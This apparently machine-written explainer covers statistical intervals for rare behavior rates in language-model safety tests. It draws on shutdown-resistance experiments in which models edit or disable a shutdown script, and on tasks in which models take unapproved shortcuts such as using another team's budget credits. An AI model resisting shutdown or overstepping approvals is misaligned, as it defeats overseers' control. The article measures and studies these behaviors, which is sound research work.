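# Statistical reporting of rare-behavior rates in language-model safety experiments

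## What a rare-behavior rate is and how it is measured

Safety researchers often want to know how frequently a language model does something its users would not want, such as deceiving them or interfering with an attempt to switch it off. They run the same test many times, count the runs in which the behavior appears, and report the count as a percentage of all runs. For many of these behaviors, the rate is only a few percent or zero.

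Small percentages are easy to over-interpret. If a model misbehaves in 3 out of 100 runs, a difference of two events would have made the reported rate 1% or 5%, and a reader who sees only "3%" cannot tell how likely either result was. The statistics needed are mostly old and fairly simple, but applying them to language models takes some care because rewriting one sentence of the prompt can change a model's behavior a great deal.

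### A shutdown test, and some vocabulary

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behavior in AI systems, designed a test that other groups have since rebuilt. A language model works at a simulated command line, where it runs a command to fetch maths problems, solves them one at a time, and has to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it receives a warning that its next request for a problem will shut the machine down. If the model makes the request anyway, it has complied, and it never gets to submit. It can instead interfere, for example by editing the shutdown script or removing the script's permission to run.

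A *trial* is one complete run of this kind, scored as showing the behavior or not. The scorer may be a program, a person or another language model. A *condition* is one fixed combination of model, prompt wording and environment, so changing any of the three creates a new condition. The *observed rate* is the number of trials that showed the behavior divided by the total number of trials. The *underlying rate* is the probability that a trial shows the behavior, or roughly the share of trials that would show it if the experimenters could keep running the same condition forever. Experimenters can't observe the underlying rate directly, so they use the observed rate to estimate it.

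Experimenters need to run the same condition more than once because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce compliance in one run and sabotage in another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this variation in how a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single run differed from the majority verdict of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that many safety tests nevertheless take one output per prompt, and others stop at some hundreds.

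### What chance alone does to a count

Suppose that every trial in a condition has the same probability *p* of showing the behavior, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on any other. The number of events *X* in *n* trials then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with *k* events and *n* − *k* non-events. C(n, k) is the number of different sequences that contain exactly *k* events. For an underlying rate of 3% and 100 trials, the formula gives these probabilities:

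| Events in 100 trials | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 14.7% |
| 2 | 22.5% |
| 3 | 22.7% |
| 4 | 17.1% |
| 5 | 10.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% |
| 7 or more | 3.1% |

Fewer than a quarter of experiments produce exactly three events, the count that matches the true rate. About one in five produces one event or none, and nearly as many produce five or more. Two teams could run the same test on the same model, make no mistakes, and publish rates of 1% and 5%. About one team in 21 would see no events, an outcome that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls false certification.

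The usual one-number summary of this scatter is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the underlying rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If *p* is 3%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points with 100 trials, more than half the rate itself, and 0.54 points with 1,000 trials. Running ten times as many trials reduces the standard error only by a factor of about three, because it shrinks with the square root of *n*. In practice nobody knows *p*, so experimenters use the observed rate instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error beside each test score. Doing so would settle many arguments about whether a small difference deserves attention.

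### Intervals and p-values in words

A 95% interval is a range of candidate values for the underlying rate, and the 95% describes the method that produces the range. If many laboratories repeated the experiment and each computed an interval from its own count, about 95% of those intervals would contain the underlying rate, provided the method's assumptions held. Any single interval either contains the rate or misses it. The choice of method for computing the interval matters at low rates.

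A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from a specific claim as the one observed, if the claim and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true. Suppose the claim is that a model's underlying rate is 3%, and a new experiment produces seven events in 100 trials. Counting only results on the high side, the p-value is 3.1%, as shown in the last row of the table. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 5% or less. One can also use p-values to build a 95% interval, by testing every possible rate and keeping those with a p-value above 5%.

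The p-value of 3.1% is calculated by assuming that the 3% claim is true, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. A large p-value would not prove the claim either. Five events in 100 would have given a p-value of 18%, but they fit an underlying rate of 5% better than one of 3%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 such misreadings. It also explains that a small p-value indicates a conflict between the data and the whole set of assumptions, without identifying which assumption is wrong. This matters a good deal for language models. Here, the underlying rate may be above 3%, or the second laboratory's prompt may have differed by a sentence.

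Training does not eliminate these errors. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including working statisticians and research-methods teachers, and found misunderstandings in every group. The questions used in the studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results into one error rate. Confidence intervals reduced some of the misreadings that occur with p-values, but many remained.

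### Three experiments

Safety experiments differ in how many trials they run and how they spread them. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), the company's interpretability team rebuilt Palisade's environment to find out why models resist shutdown. They ran 1,000 trials per condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a trial as compliant only if the model's next action after the warning was to request another problem. Under the original instructions, Gemini did so 7% of the time; more often it tried to submit early, save its results or read the files behind the shutdown. Compliance rose to 84% when the team changed the opening message to warn that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it. In a third wording, the team made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over everything else. They also told the model to keep requesting problems,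 because in some trials Gemini had stopped issuing commands, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Compliance reached 100% and stayed there when the team told Gemini that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every trial under the clarified wordings, with 500 trials per condition.

The second experiment was much smaller. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety, repeated the shutdown test on o4-mini with Palisade's code. Each condition had 100 trials. The scoring program checked for a file that appears only when the model interferes with the shutdown mechanism, so a model that only looked around before complying would not be counted as interfering. With a prompt that asked the model to allow the shutdown, o4-mini interfered in about 15% of trials. The write-up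 gives a standard error of 3.6 points, which matches the formula above, and a 95% interval from 8% to 22%. It lists Palisade's figure for the same model and condition as 23.4%, from 1,000 trials. With prompts modeled on Google DeepMind's clarified wording, the participant saw no interference in 100 trials.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested a broader range of situations with seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud-computing budget is about to run out. The model can scale down services and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without approval from the finance department. Each task comes in eight variants that alter circumstances such as monitoring, the stakes, or whether the official procedure works at all. Ten models attempted every variant of every task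 three times, which makes 7 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 trials. A program checked the state of the environment for evidence of the shortcut and found 84 cases. The researchers added two by hand, bringing the total to 86, or 5.1% of trials.

This 5.1% is a different kind of number from BlueDot's 15% because it averages the underlying rates of 560 conditions, each with three trials, for 1,680 trials in total. Those rates clearly varied widely. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 trials each. Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 trials in the baseline variant and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed.

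The average therefore depends on which variants the designers included. Without the blocked-procedure variant, it would have been 49 out of 1,470, or 3.3%. Two other variants expressly permit the shortcut, and the published differences between variants imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from those two. A reader who doesn't count a permitted shortcut as misbehavior would drop them and get 68 out of 1,260, or 5.4%. None of the three figures is the true rate, since each is an average over a different set of conditions.

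| Experiment | Models | Trials | What counts as the behavior | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 1,000 per condition for Gemini, 500 for the others | Any action other than immediately requesting the next problem | Gemini: 93%, 16% and 0% as the instructions became clearer |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | 100 per condition | Interference with the shutdown mechanism | 15%, then 0% with clarified prompts |
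| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Ten models | 3 per condition, 1,680 in all | Use of the task's designated shortcut | 5.1% on average |

### What a rate depends on

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of shutdown resistance depends on the instructions it is given. Google DeepMind's three figures come from the same model, environment and scoring rule, yet changing the wording of the opening message moved the rate from 93% to zero.

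The rate also depends on the scoring rule. The 16% for Gemini and the 15% for o4-mini, which come from two laboratories, are not directly comparable. The models differ, and the 16% includes trials in which Gemini only listed the files in a directory, which would not have been counted under BlueDot's rule.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, shows the same dependence. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and ran 63,000 such tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions with real software developers. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on the programming tasks and 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Each figure for Qwen comes from 3,000 tests, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Fable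 5 never resisted on the command-line tasks when it could verify who had sent the request, but in separate runs where it could not, it kept working in 23% of tests.

The binomial standard error measures only chance, which is one of the things that can make a published rate misleading. More trials shrink this error, but a thousand trials of one prompt give a precise rate only for that prompt and don't show how a reworded version would change it. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the questions on the test are themselves a sample.

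Selection is harder for readers to spot. *Instrumental Choices* contains 70 model-task pairs, and the highest of the 70 observed rates will tend to look alarming partly because it was picked from so many. The same problem arises when a researcher tries several prompts and reports the one that worked.

Scorers make mistakes, and when the behavior is rare, a few mistakes can be a sizable part of the count. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had language models re-examine the 86 positive trials, the transcripts of 83 contained evidence of what looked like a deliberate shortcut. In two of the other three, the scoring program had apparently misclassified a command that read a file as an attempt to write one.

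## Put an interval around a rate of a few percent

BlueDot's interval of 8% to 22% comes from the formula most introductory statistics courses teach, which works tolerably for 15 events in 100 trials. For one or two events, it produces intervals that start below zero and miss the underlying rate far more often than one time in 20. Better formulas have existed since 1927 and are just as easy to use with software.

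All the formulas below assume, as the binomial distribution does, that trials are independent and share a single underlying rate. Pooling trials from several prompts or scenarios breaks that assumption, so the interval needs to be wider.

### The textbook interval

Statisticians call the textbook version the Wald interval. It takes the observed rate, written p̂, and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

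p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve with 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the center. For 15 events in 100 trials, the standard error is 3.57 percentage points, so the interval extends 7.0 points on either side of 15%, from 8.0% to 22.0%.

The formula relies on two approximations, and both get worse near zero. It treats the scatter of observed rates as symmetric, although a count of events can't fall below zero and can easily be higher than expected. It also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so an experiment that happens to produce too few events gets an interval that is both too low and too narrow.

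Two events in 100 trials give a Wald interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though a rate can't be negative. With 14 or more trials, the lower end is below zero for any count of one, two or three events, and running more trials doesn't help unless they produce more events. Cutting the interval off at zero leaves the upper end too low. With no events, the interval shrinks to a single point. BlueDot's write-up therefore lists a standard error of 0.0 for the clarified prompts, which taken literally would mean that 100 trials had established a rate of exactly zero.

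### Wilson's interval

In 1927 the statistician E. B. Wilson fixed most of this with one change. Instead of using the standard error at the observed rate, Wilson tested each candidate rate *p* with the standard error that *p* itself implies. A candidate stays in the interval if

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the underlying rate in the shutdown test were 8.5%, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and an observed rate of 15% would be 2.3 standard errors away. Wilson's interval therefore excludes 8.5%. The Wald interval includes it because it uses the larger standard error calculated from the observed 15%.

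Nobody has to test the candidates one by one. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With *x* events and z = 1.96, they are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For 15 events in 100, the first term is 16.92/103.84, or 16.3%, and the second is 7.0 points, so the interval is 9.3% to 23.3%. It is no wider than the Wald interval, but both ends are 1.3 points higher. This is because the first term is close to the rate one would get after adding two imaginary events and two imaginary non-events to the data, which pulls a low estimate upward. The lower end cannot fall below zero.

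The same write-up quotes an interval of 20.9% to 26.1% for Palisade's 23.4% of 1,000 trials. Wilson's formula gives the same interval for 234 events, while the Wald formula gives 20.8% to 26.0%. The two intervals that BlueDot prints side by side therefore seem to come from different formulas. The choice of formula makes little difference at these counts, but the apparent inconsistency is a good reason to name the method.

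### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Wilson's method still uses the bell curve as an approximation. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, works directly with the binomial distribution. For 15 events in 100 trials, its ends are the two rates that satisfy

P(15 or more events, if the rate is p_low) = 2.5%

P(15 or fewer events, if the rate is p_high) = 2.5%

The solutions are 8.6% and 23.5%. If the true rate were below 8.6%, a count of 15 or more would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 23.5%, a count of 15 or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

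At least 95% of Clopper-Pearson intervals will contain the underlying rate, whatever that rate is and however few trials there are. Wald and Wilson intervals lack this guarantee. Many textbooks call the Clopper-Pearson method "exact" because of it, which is a little misleading, since the method's coverage is usually above 95%. Counts are whole numbers, so the method can rarely leave out exactly 2.5% on each side, and it leaves out less instead.

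### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the experiment, and uses the data to update it. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution. Two priors are common when researchers don't want to build in an opinion. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near the two extremes. After *x* events in *n* trials, the updated distributions are

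uniform prior: Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1)

Jeffreys prior: Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½)

where Beta is a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. For 15 events in 100, the uniform prior gives 9.3% to 23.3% and the Jeffreys prior gives 9.0% to 23.0%.

Given the prior and the data, the underlying rate has a 95% probability of lying inside one of these intervals. People often want to say the same about the other intervals, which don't support that statement. The same distribution also gives the probability that the rate exceeds a given threshold. With the uniform prior, the probability that o4-mini's underlying rate exceeds 10% is about 96%. These probabilities depend on the prior, and a uniform prior is a poor match for what anyone believes about a rare behavior, since it makes a rate above 50% as likely as one below. Bayesian intervals also don't guarantee 95% coverage at every underlying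 rate, although the two described here usually come close.

### Small counts in 100 and 1,000 trials

The methods nearly agree at 15 events. They separate at smaller counts:

| Events and trials | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.1% to 4.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 2 in 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.4% to 6.3% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
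| 5 in 100 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.9% to 10.6% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.4% to 1.6% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 1.3% to 3.1% | 1.3% to 3.0% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.8% to 6.5% | 3.8% to 6.5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

The uniform-prior interval matches Wilson's to one decimal place in every row.

One event in 100 trials is compatible with an underlying rate above 5%, which the Wald interval would rule out. The same observed rate in 1,000 trials is compatible with underlying rates up to about 1.8%, and the choice of formula then moves the ends of the interval by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

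Counts this small are common. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) tested eight models in 17 staged scenes, with 100 sessions for each model in each scene, and counted how often a model claimed to be taking a real-world action that it could not take, such as calling the police. In one scene, a violent argument between a couple, Claude Sonnet 5 made such a claim in two of its 100 sessions and Mistral Large in five. Lee gives a Wilson interval for every rate, and the second and third rows show the Wilson intervals for these two counts.

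With fewer trials, the intervals become so wide that a percentage is hardly worth reporting. *Instrumental Choices* ran three trials per condition, so a single use of the shortcut gives a Wilson interval from 6% to 79%.

### How often the intervals contain the rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the methods for language-model tests by simulating results from known rates. They drew 100 rates uniformly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent trials), or 80,000 sets in all. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate.

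With 100 trials, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and their coverage was worse with smaller samples. Wilson and uniform-prior intervals had coverage close to 95% at all four sample sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The bootstrap also fell short. This popular method draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples for each set. Resampling cannot produce an outcome that is missing from the original sample, so if none of 30 trials showed the behavior, none of the resamples will either, and the interval shrinks to a point, as the Wald interval does.

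The result for the Bayesian interval is less impressive than it looks, because 95% Bayesian intervals must have 95% average coverage when the simulated rates are drawn from the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with rates drawn from other distributions. The uniform-prior intervals then tended to be too wide in small samples, but less so as the samples grew.

A more serious limitation for rare behaviors is that only about one in 20 of the simulated rates would have been below 5%. The average of 92.5% mostly describes models that do something 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. The authors also ran simulations at fixed rates, including 95%, which is the mirror image of 5%, but went no closer to the edge. For lower rates, one can calculate coverage exactly, by adding up the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain the rate. With 100 trials, the results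 are:

| Underlying rate | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 2% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 3% | 80.2% | 96.9% | 92.1% | 98.9% |
| 4% | 90.6% | 93.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 98.3% |

When the true rate is 1%, more than a third of Wald intervals don't contain it. Nearly all of these failures come from experiments with no events, where the interval is a single point at zero.

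At an underlying rate of 3%, 19.5% of experiments produce a Wald interval entirely below the rate and only 0.3% produce one entirely above it, so the errors almost always make the model look safer than it is. Wilson intervals that miss the 3% rate all lie above it, which is preferable in safety work because they only occasionally overstate the danger, while Wald intervals regularly understate it.

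### Why coverage jumps up and down

The Wald interval does worse at 3% than at 2% because one event in 100 gives an interval ending at 2.95%. Every experiment with a single event therefore produces an interval that includes a true rate of 2% but misses one of 3%.

In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed that these jumps persist in surprisingly large samples. When the true rate is 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The extra trial moves the upper end of the interval for one event from just above 0.5% to just below it, so the interval now misses the true rate in the roughly 15% of experiments that produce exactly one event. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials, then falls to 85.2% at 954, where the interval for two events also starts to miss the true rate.

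Textbooks usually restrict the Wald interval to cases with at least five expected events and five expected non-events. Brown and colleagues proved that coverage can still drop to 87.5% under that rule, and to 92.6% if the threshold is ten. Researchers also can't check whether the rule is met without knowing the underlying rate.

The coverage of every fixed-formula method jumps up and down as the underlying rate changes, because event counts are whole numbers. Wilson's jumps are much smaller over most of the range. Its coverage is lowest, at about 84%, when the underlying rate is just under 0.18 divided by the number of trials, or about 0.18% for 100 trials. At that rate, a single event produces an interval that starts just above the rate and so misses it. In large samples, Wilson's coverage stays at or above roughly 92% when the expected number of events is at least one.

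### The dispute over a default

Miller recommends the Wald approach as standard practice for language-model tests. The approach relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title by Bowyer and colleagues), which implies that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases and notes that Inspect, the testing framework the BlueDot participant used, has the required standard error built in.

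Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approach works with thousands of questions, but they object that many modern tests have only tens or hundreds, and that there is no clear number at which a sample becomes large enough. They see little reason to risk using it when Wilson and Bayesian intervals are as easy to compute, perform no worse in large samples and do much better in small ones.

This objection is right for rare behaviors, and it could go further. The Wald approach is reasonable for Miller's worked examples, in which imaginary models score between 63% and 91.5% on tests with 164 to 9,622 questions. The title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues limits its warning to tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, but even 592 trials are too few for the Wald approach at a rate of 0.5%. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the number of events, so 2,000 trials with three events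 are still a small sample.

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless a guarantee of at least 95% coverage is essential. That is fair on average, but most of the extra width is at the lower end. For one, two, five or 15 events in 100, its upper end is within about 0.2 percentage points of Wilson's. Someone who mainly wants to know how high the rate could be can therefore have the guarantee with little loss of precision.

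Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) needed that guarantee in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* because they wanted rigorous limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They began by applying Clopper-Pearson to repeated samples. In their example, they found no harmful answers at a lower temperature, which makes the model's word choices less random, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At a higher temperature they found four. They concluded that ordinary sampling needs a very large number of trials to give a useful lower limit on a tiny probability, and they developed another method for that purpose.

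Brown and colleagues prefer the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer. For larger samples they suggest the Agresti-Coull interval because it is simple to teach. It adds about two events and two non-events to the data and then applies the Wald formula. But it is a poor choice for rare events. For one event in 100, it runs from −0.4% to 6.0%. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, who devised the interval, say in a comment published with the article that they would use it in elementary courses and Wilson's in statistical practice.

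### How precise is precise enough?

An interval of plus or minus four points is reasonably precise around a rate of 40% but useless around a rate of 1%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, therefore propose judging precision by the relative margin of error, which is half the width of the interval divided by the rate. They recommend aiming for a value between 0.1 and 0.5. BlueDot's 15%, plus or minus 7 points, has a relative margin of 0.47, just inside that range. Five events in 100 give 0.85 by the Wald formula, which is well outside it.

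Rearranging that formula gives the number of trials needed for a relative margin *r*:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p)/(r² × p)

For a relative margin of 0.5, this comes to about 290 trials at a rate of 5%, 500 at 3% and 1,520 at 1%. The expected number of events is close to 15 in each case. In general, when the rate is low, a relative margin of *r* requires about 3.84/*r*² events, so a margin of 0.1 requires nearly 400 events. The formula also requires an initial guess at *p*, which can come from a small pilot run or an earlier study.

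McGrath and Burke also use relative precision to partly defend the Wald interval. They find that the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals perform similarly when researchers require a relative margin of 0.5 or less. For example, at a rate of 1% with 1,600 trials, coverage is 94.0% for Wald, 95.9% for Wilson and 97.1% for Clopper-Pearson. The Wald interval fails worst in experiments too small for any method to measure the rate well.

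That is true, but it doesn't help someone who can run only 100 trials and has to report them honestly. McGrath and Burke looked for the sample size beyond which coverage always stays within one percentage point of 95% and the relative margin never exceeds 0.5. Even by this standard, Wilson's interval does best. At a rate of 1%, it needs 2,600 trials, compared with 8,000 for the Wald interval and 10,000 for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson needs so many because coverage above 96% fails the standard, just as coverage below 94% does.

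Their planning formulas probably overstate how many extra trials Clopper-Pearson needs. For a relative margin of 0.4 at a rate of 10%, the formulas give 300 trials for Clopper-Pearson and 220 for Wilson, or about 40% more. But by their calculations of average width, Clopper-Pearson reaches the same margin at about 240 trials, so its coverage guarantee probably requires closer to 10% more trials than Wilson.

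### Which interval to report

Wilson's is the best default for a single low rate. Other choices make sense in particular situations:

| Situation | Interval |
|---|---|
| One condition, repeated independently, with at least one event | Wilson |
| A safety claim that the rate lies below some limit | Clopper-Pearson |
| A Bayesian analysis, or a need for the probability that the rate exceeds some limit | Jeffreys or uniform prior, with the prior named |
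| No events | Clopper-Pearson upper limit, never a standard error of zero |
| Trials that share prompts, scenarios or models | A method that allows for the grouping |

If a claim concerns only the upper limit, researchers can place the whole 5% chance of error on that side. One event in 100 then gives a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 4.7% instead of 5.4%. Researchers should choose the one-sided interval before seeing the data and state that they used it. SciPy, a free Python library, can compute both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

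A report should give the number of times the behavior occurred and the number of trials as well as the percentage, so that readers can recompute the interval with another method. It should also name the interval method and the experimental condition. For the shutdown test, one sentence is enough: "With a prompt asking it to allow shutdown, o4-mini interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 15 of 100 independent trials (15%; 95% Wilson interval, 9% to 23%); all trials used the same prompt and environment."

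## Report a test in which the behavior never occurred

BlueDot reports a standard error of 0.0 for the clarified prompts, but the textbook formula gives that value whenever the count is zero, however few the trials. Bowyer and colleagues show the same failure of the formula on a real tool-use test with only 20 questions. A count of zero limits how high the underlying rate could plausibly be, but it does not prove that the rate is zero.

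### The rule of three

If the underlying rate is *p*, a single trial has a probability of 1 − *p* of not showing the behavior. The probability that *n* independent trials all stay clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as the rate rises. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials, the limit is 2.95%. Any higher rate would produce 100 clean trials less than one time in 20.

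Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is simple enough to calculate mentally.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of the article's examples. An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk. That is 12 times the known risk of the old agent, so 167 patients are too few to show that the new agent is as safe.

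Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three for samples above 30. It is close even at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper limits on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such series.

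### Why some methods give 3.7/n

The upper limit of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is the rate at which a test with no occurrences has a probability of 2.5% instead of 5%. Nazeri and colleagues give the general formula for this limit as 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the total chance of error. Since −ln(0.025) is 3.69, the limit is about 3.7/n. At the 99% confidence level in their example, it is about 5.3/n.

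Wilson's interval reaches nearly the same place by another route. With no events, its upper end is exactly 3.84/(n + 3.84).

Either version is fine if the team chose it in advance. But if a team uses two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals for positive counts and switches to 3/n when the count is zero, the method no longer guarantees 95% coverage. With 100 trials and an underlying rate of 3.1%, for example, only about 94% of its intervals would contain the rate.

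### The published zeros

| Result | One-sided limit | Two-sided limit | Chance of a clean run if the rate were 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, o4-mini: 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 90% |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5: 0 of 168 each | 1.8% | 2.2% | 85% |
| Google DeepMind, o3 and o4-mini: 0 of 500 each | 0.60% | 0.74% | 61% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 37% |

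Both columns of limits use the Clopper-Pearson method. The last column gives the probability that each experiment would miss a behavior that occurs, on average, once in 1,000 trials. That probability is more than a third even for the largest experiment.

A limit applies only to the behavior the scorer could detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked before claiming "zero events", as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Google DeepMind's limits under its strict scoring rule cover snooping and stalling as well as sabotage, while BlueDot's limit of 3% covers only sabotage.

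The 168 trials in *Instrumental Choices* consist of three trials in each of 56 conditions, so the 1.8% upper limit applies to the model's average rate over those conditions. The limit holds even if the rates differ, because for a given average rate, zero occurrences are most likely when every condition has the same rate. For any single condition, three trials without the behavior give an upper limit of 63%. A model that took the shortcut half the time in one condition and never in the other 55 would average 0.9%, and would have a one in eight chance of never taking it in the 168 trials. A claim about workplace tasks in general would need a higher limit, because seven tasks are a small sample of them.

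The number of trials can be wrong too. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested a checker for the work of AI agents by giving it 209 deliberately broken programs and 62 sound ones. The checker accepted none of the broken ones, and an early version of the paper used all 271 programs to calculate an upper limit of 1.4% on the rate of wrong acceptances. An outside reviewer noticed that a sound program can't be wrongly accepted. Using only the 209 broken programs raised the limit to 1.8%. Similarly, a shutdown trial that crashes before the warning appears gives the model no chance to resist, so researchers shouldn't count it as a trial without resistance.

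Attempts that build on one another raise a similar problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers an expert who tries a hundred prompts on a model, adapting each to the previous answer. Those hundred prompts make up one trial of the expert's whole campaign, so putting *n* = 100 into the formula would badly overstate the evidence.

### How many trials it takes to see one event

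The same equation, solved for *n*, gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one event:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, an experiment needs 59 independent trials if the underlying rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Similarly, Onakpoya (2017) notes in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a reaction that affects one in 1,000.

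A single event is weak evidence for a finding because it could be a scoring mistake. If the behavior occurs at a rate of 0.1%, a test needs about 4,700 trials for a 95% chance of observing it at least twice, and about 6,300 for at least three times. At rates of one in 10,000 or lower, counting events directly takes so many trials that researchers turn to other methods.

A clean run can also distinguish some pairs of rates much better than others. The red-teaming paper measures this by dividing the probability of a clean run under one rate by its probability under another. By this measure, Google DeepMind's 1,000 clean trials are about 150 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.6 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. The trials are therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% but barely help distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

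### From 1,000 trials to a million uses

Even an upper limit of 0.3% is consistent with up to about 3,000 events in a million uses. BlueDot's limit is consistent with up to about 30,000. Both figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely throughout a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A behavior with a rate of one in 100,000 would not appear in 99% of 1,000-trial experiments, but it would occur about ten times in a million uses.

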